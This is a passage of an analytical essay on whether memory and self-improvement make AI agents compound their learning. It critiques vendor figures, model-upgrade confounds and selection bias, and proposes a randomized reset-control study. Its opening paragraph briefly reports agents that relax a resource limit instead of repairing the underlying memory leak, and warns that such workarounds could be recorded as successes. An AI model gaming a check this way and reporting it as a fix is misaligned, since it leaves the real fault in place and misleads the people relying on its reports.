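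The agents were tested on a benchmark rather than in live operation, and their reports came from an earlier run of that benchmark. The result is good evidence of memorization, but a single earlier run can't show whether the agents would keep improving through a tenth. Li and colleagues say that knowledge compounds within an application, but leave open whether it transfers to other applications. Their agents sometimes relax a resource limit instead of repairing the memory leak that caused the failure. If a report recorded this as a success, later agents might copy it.

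### Results without a comparison group

The figures AI companies publish about their customers are larger and much harder to interpret. In its announcement of memory, Anthropic says that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97%, costs by 27% and delays by 34%, and that Wisedocs, which processes documents, verified them 30% faster. Anthropic doesn't specify the models, the length of the trials or any comparison group.

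Anthropic's interview *Inside Rakuten’s plan to turn every employee into a builder* describes the Rakuten result differently. It applies the 97% to "initial critical errors" in a pilot and reports that costs and delays both fell by more than 30%. Rakuten may have counted different things or measured at different times. A 97% reduction leaves only 3 of every 100 errors, so this measure has almost no room to show later gains.

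Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, reported a roughly sixfold rise in completion rates in its tests of dreaming. The starting rate must have been about 17% or lower, since a completion rate can't exceed 100%. The agents had learned workarounds for particular file types and tools, which could produce a large one-off gain if problems with those files and tools had been blocking most of the work.

Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026) reports another Harvey experiment, in which a loop of attempts, grading and repairs raised an agent's average score on 12 legal tasks from 40.8% to 87.7%. Harvey called the experiment small-scale. Both scores come from the same tasks the loop was used to improve, so they don't show how the agent would do on new ones.

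The most detailed record comes from a tax pilot by OpenAI and Thrive Holdings. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) describes Tax AI, which processed 7,000 American tax returns for a network of accounting firms. The software compares each draft with the return the accountants filed, and people help separate real errors from preferences. Codex then investigates recurring errors, changes the code and tests it, and engineers review the change. Both companies benefit from a good result, because OpenAI sells Codex and Thrive is an owner of the accounting business.

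At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did, and results kept improving through the tax season. The pilot also cut preparation time by about a third and raised throughput by about 50%. These figures probably describe the same gain, because an accountant who needs two thirds of the time for each return can prepare 1.5 times as many.

Srinivasan and colleagues add that each new capability saved more time than the one before. They explain that the later forms take people longer to complete by hand, so the growing savings are not evidence of compounding. The work on rental income is more relevant. It took about six weeks and substantial engineering effort to reach 90% precision and recall, and it produced tests and methods that made two other complicated forms easier to support. If those forms had taken, say, four weeks and then two,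 with the same engineering effort, that would be evidence that learning had sped up, but the post doesn't report how long they took.

### How an upgrade can look like learning

| Evidence | Compared with | Length | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: merged pull requests | Agents without memory | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Rakuten and Wisedocs | No group described | Not stated | Not stated |
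| Jain: Tab | Previous model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jackson and colleagues: Composer | Users of another version | Not stated | Updates continued, but benefit to users not stated |
| Li and colleagues: repair times | Same agents without stored reports | One earlier run | Not tested |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: tax returns | Same product at launch | Six weeks for the main figure | Still improving |

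Even a long record of improvement would be hard to attribute to stored experience, because companies upgrade their models while their agents accumulate it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week before it launched its memory feature. Yusuke Kaji, the Rakuten manager who described the memory pilot, reports in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* that the new model resolved three times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 on Rakuten's own software benchmark.

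Suppose a company upgraded its agent's model and turned on memory a week later, and the agent completed 20% of its tasks with the old model and 60% with the new one (the numbers are invented). A before-and-after comparison would show success tripling, even if memory had contributed nothing. In that case, agents with wiped memories would also have risen to 60%, so a reset control would correctly show no gain from memory. Anthropic doesn't date Rakuten's pilot, so we can't tell whether the model upgrade affected the 97% figure.

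A reset control doesn't fully remove the problem, because the new model may also be better at using memory files, as Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is. The gain could therefore increase on the day of the upgrade without the agent learning anything new. Such upgrades are frequent. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists three more Opus models since 4.7. Cursor released Composer 2 in the same month that it published its results for Composer 1.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Harvey launched its memory feature and its first in-house model on the same day in August (Harvey, 2026, *Introducing Harvey II*).

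Users also contribute to an agent's improvement. In *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn*, Jozefiak (2026) describes six months with a personal agent and credits its progress to corrections rather than a memory feature. Jozefiak sells kits for building such agents. If each correction produces one lesson, the store grows only as fast as people correct the agent, so its growth slows as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Some of the apparent learning may also come from users getting better at giving instructions.

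The work given to agents also changes. Kaji says Rakuten's staff used to break work into well-defined pieces and now give agents a goal. Success rates from before and after that change therefore measure performance on different kinds of tasks.

Finally, companies have little reason to publish failures. Suppose 20 customers try a feature that has no effect, and chance makes their results vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results will show an improvement of about 28 points. Publishing only the best result could easily produce a figure like Wisedocs' 30%, though not one like Rakuten's 97%.

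### A study that a company could run

A company with many agents could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning its projects to two groups and using the same model and harness in both for at least six months. Agents in one group would keep their memory, and agents in the other would be the reset control. The company should assign whole projects instead of single tasks, because an agent with memory might leave better documentation in the code, which a wiped agent on the same project could then read.

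A third group could stop adding memories after the first month but keep using the old ones. If it did as well as the group that kept learning, the later experience would have added nothing. Codex already has separate settings for creating and using memories, so adding this group would take little extra engineering.

For each task, the company would record whether people accepted the result, how many minutes they spent correcting it, and the full computing cost, including writing and consolidating memories. It should separately count the time people spend correcting the agent's notes. Otherwise, an agent whose notes take an engineer an hour a day to maintain might appear to be learning by itself.

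The company would compare the gains from month to month to see whether the benefit was growing. To tell compounding from steady accumulation, it would also give both groups a new kind of work every month and check whether the group with memory needed fewer and fewer attempts and corrections, relative to the wiped group, to reach a set standard.

With GitHub's merge rates and the usual statistical standards, such a study would need about 370 tasks per group to detect a gain of 7 points. To detect that the gain had grown from 7 points in the first month to 9 in the sixth, it would need about 9,000 tasks per group in each of those two months. GitHub could probably run a study this large. It must have had thousands of rated comments in each group, and probably more than 10,000, to get the statistical significance it reports for a 2-point difference in review feedback.

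### Whether early adopters keep their lead

Companies that sell agents often say that customers should start early because experience compounds. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* describes two hypothetical teams that launch identical agents on the same day. Only one team sets up a loop for its agent to learn from its work, and after three months that agent is far better and cheaper to run. Salesforce argues that a company owns what its agents have learned, whereas it only rents the model, which competitors can rent too.

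The two teams are hypothetical, and Salesforce sells the agents. The main real example is DoorDash, whose automated evaluations of food data were about 20% more accurate than typical human reviewers and, by DoorDash's account, made development ten times faster. This shows that a loop can be worth building, but testing whether it creates a lasting lead would require a competitor that started later.

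In the stock model, a lead lasts only if compounding is strong. If each company's store levels off at 50 lessons, as in the earlier example, and one company starts six months before the other, the later company will have 90% as many lessons as the earlier one within about four months of starting. If each store instead grew by 2% a day, the earlier company would always have about 35 times as many lessons as the later one. Such growth requires a φ of 1, but the puzzle experiments in the previous section gave about 0.2.

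Much of what agents learn is also useless to competitors. Not knowing how to start another firm's billing database, for example, puts them at no disadvantage. Companies that sell agents would have a larger advantage if they could pool what their agents learn from different customers, but many promise not to. GitHub keeps memories within the repository they came from. Harvey says that client data never moves between workspaces and that it never trains models on its memories of lawyers' preferences. A new customer of either company therefore starts with an empty store.

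The measured advantage for a company that can pool user data has been modest so far. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users in each round of training and has reported gains of 2% to 3% in user satisfaction and lasting edits. It has not published how the gain depends on the amount of data, which a competitor would need to know.

Anthropic lets developers export memory files, so these don't tie a customer firmly to one supplier either, although a different model may make less use of them. A model trained on a firm's own work could be harder to move to another supplier. Harvey plans to build such models with its customers and expects two firms' models to diverge. That would mean each model suits its own firm, but it wouldn't show that the firm that started first stays ahead.

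Records of expert corrections may keep their value longest, because a company can use them to test every new model it considers. The accountants in the tax pilot produced these records as part of their normal work. But a later competitor might catch up quickly, since Tax AI made most of its reported progress in six weeks.
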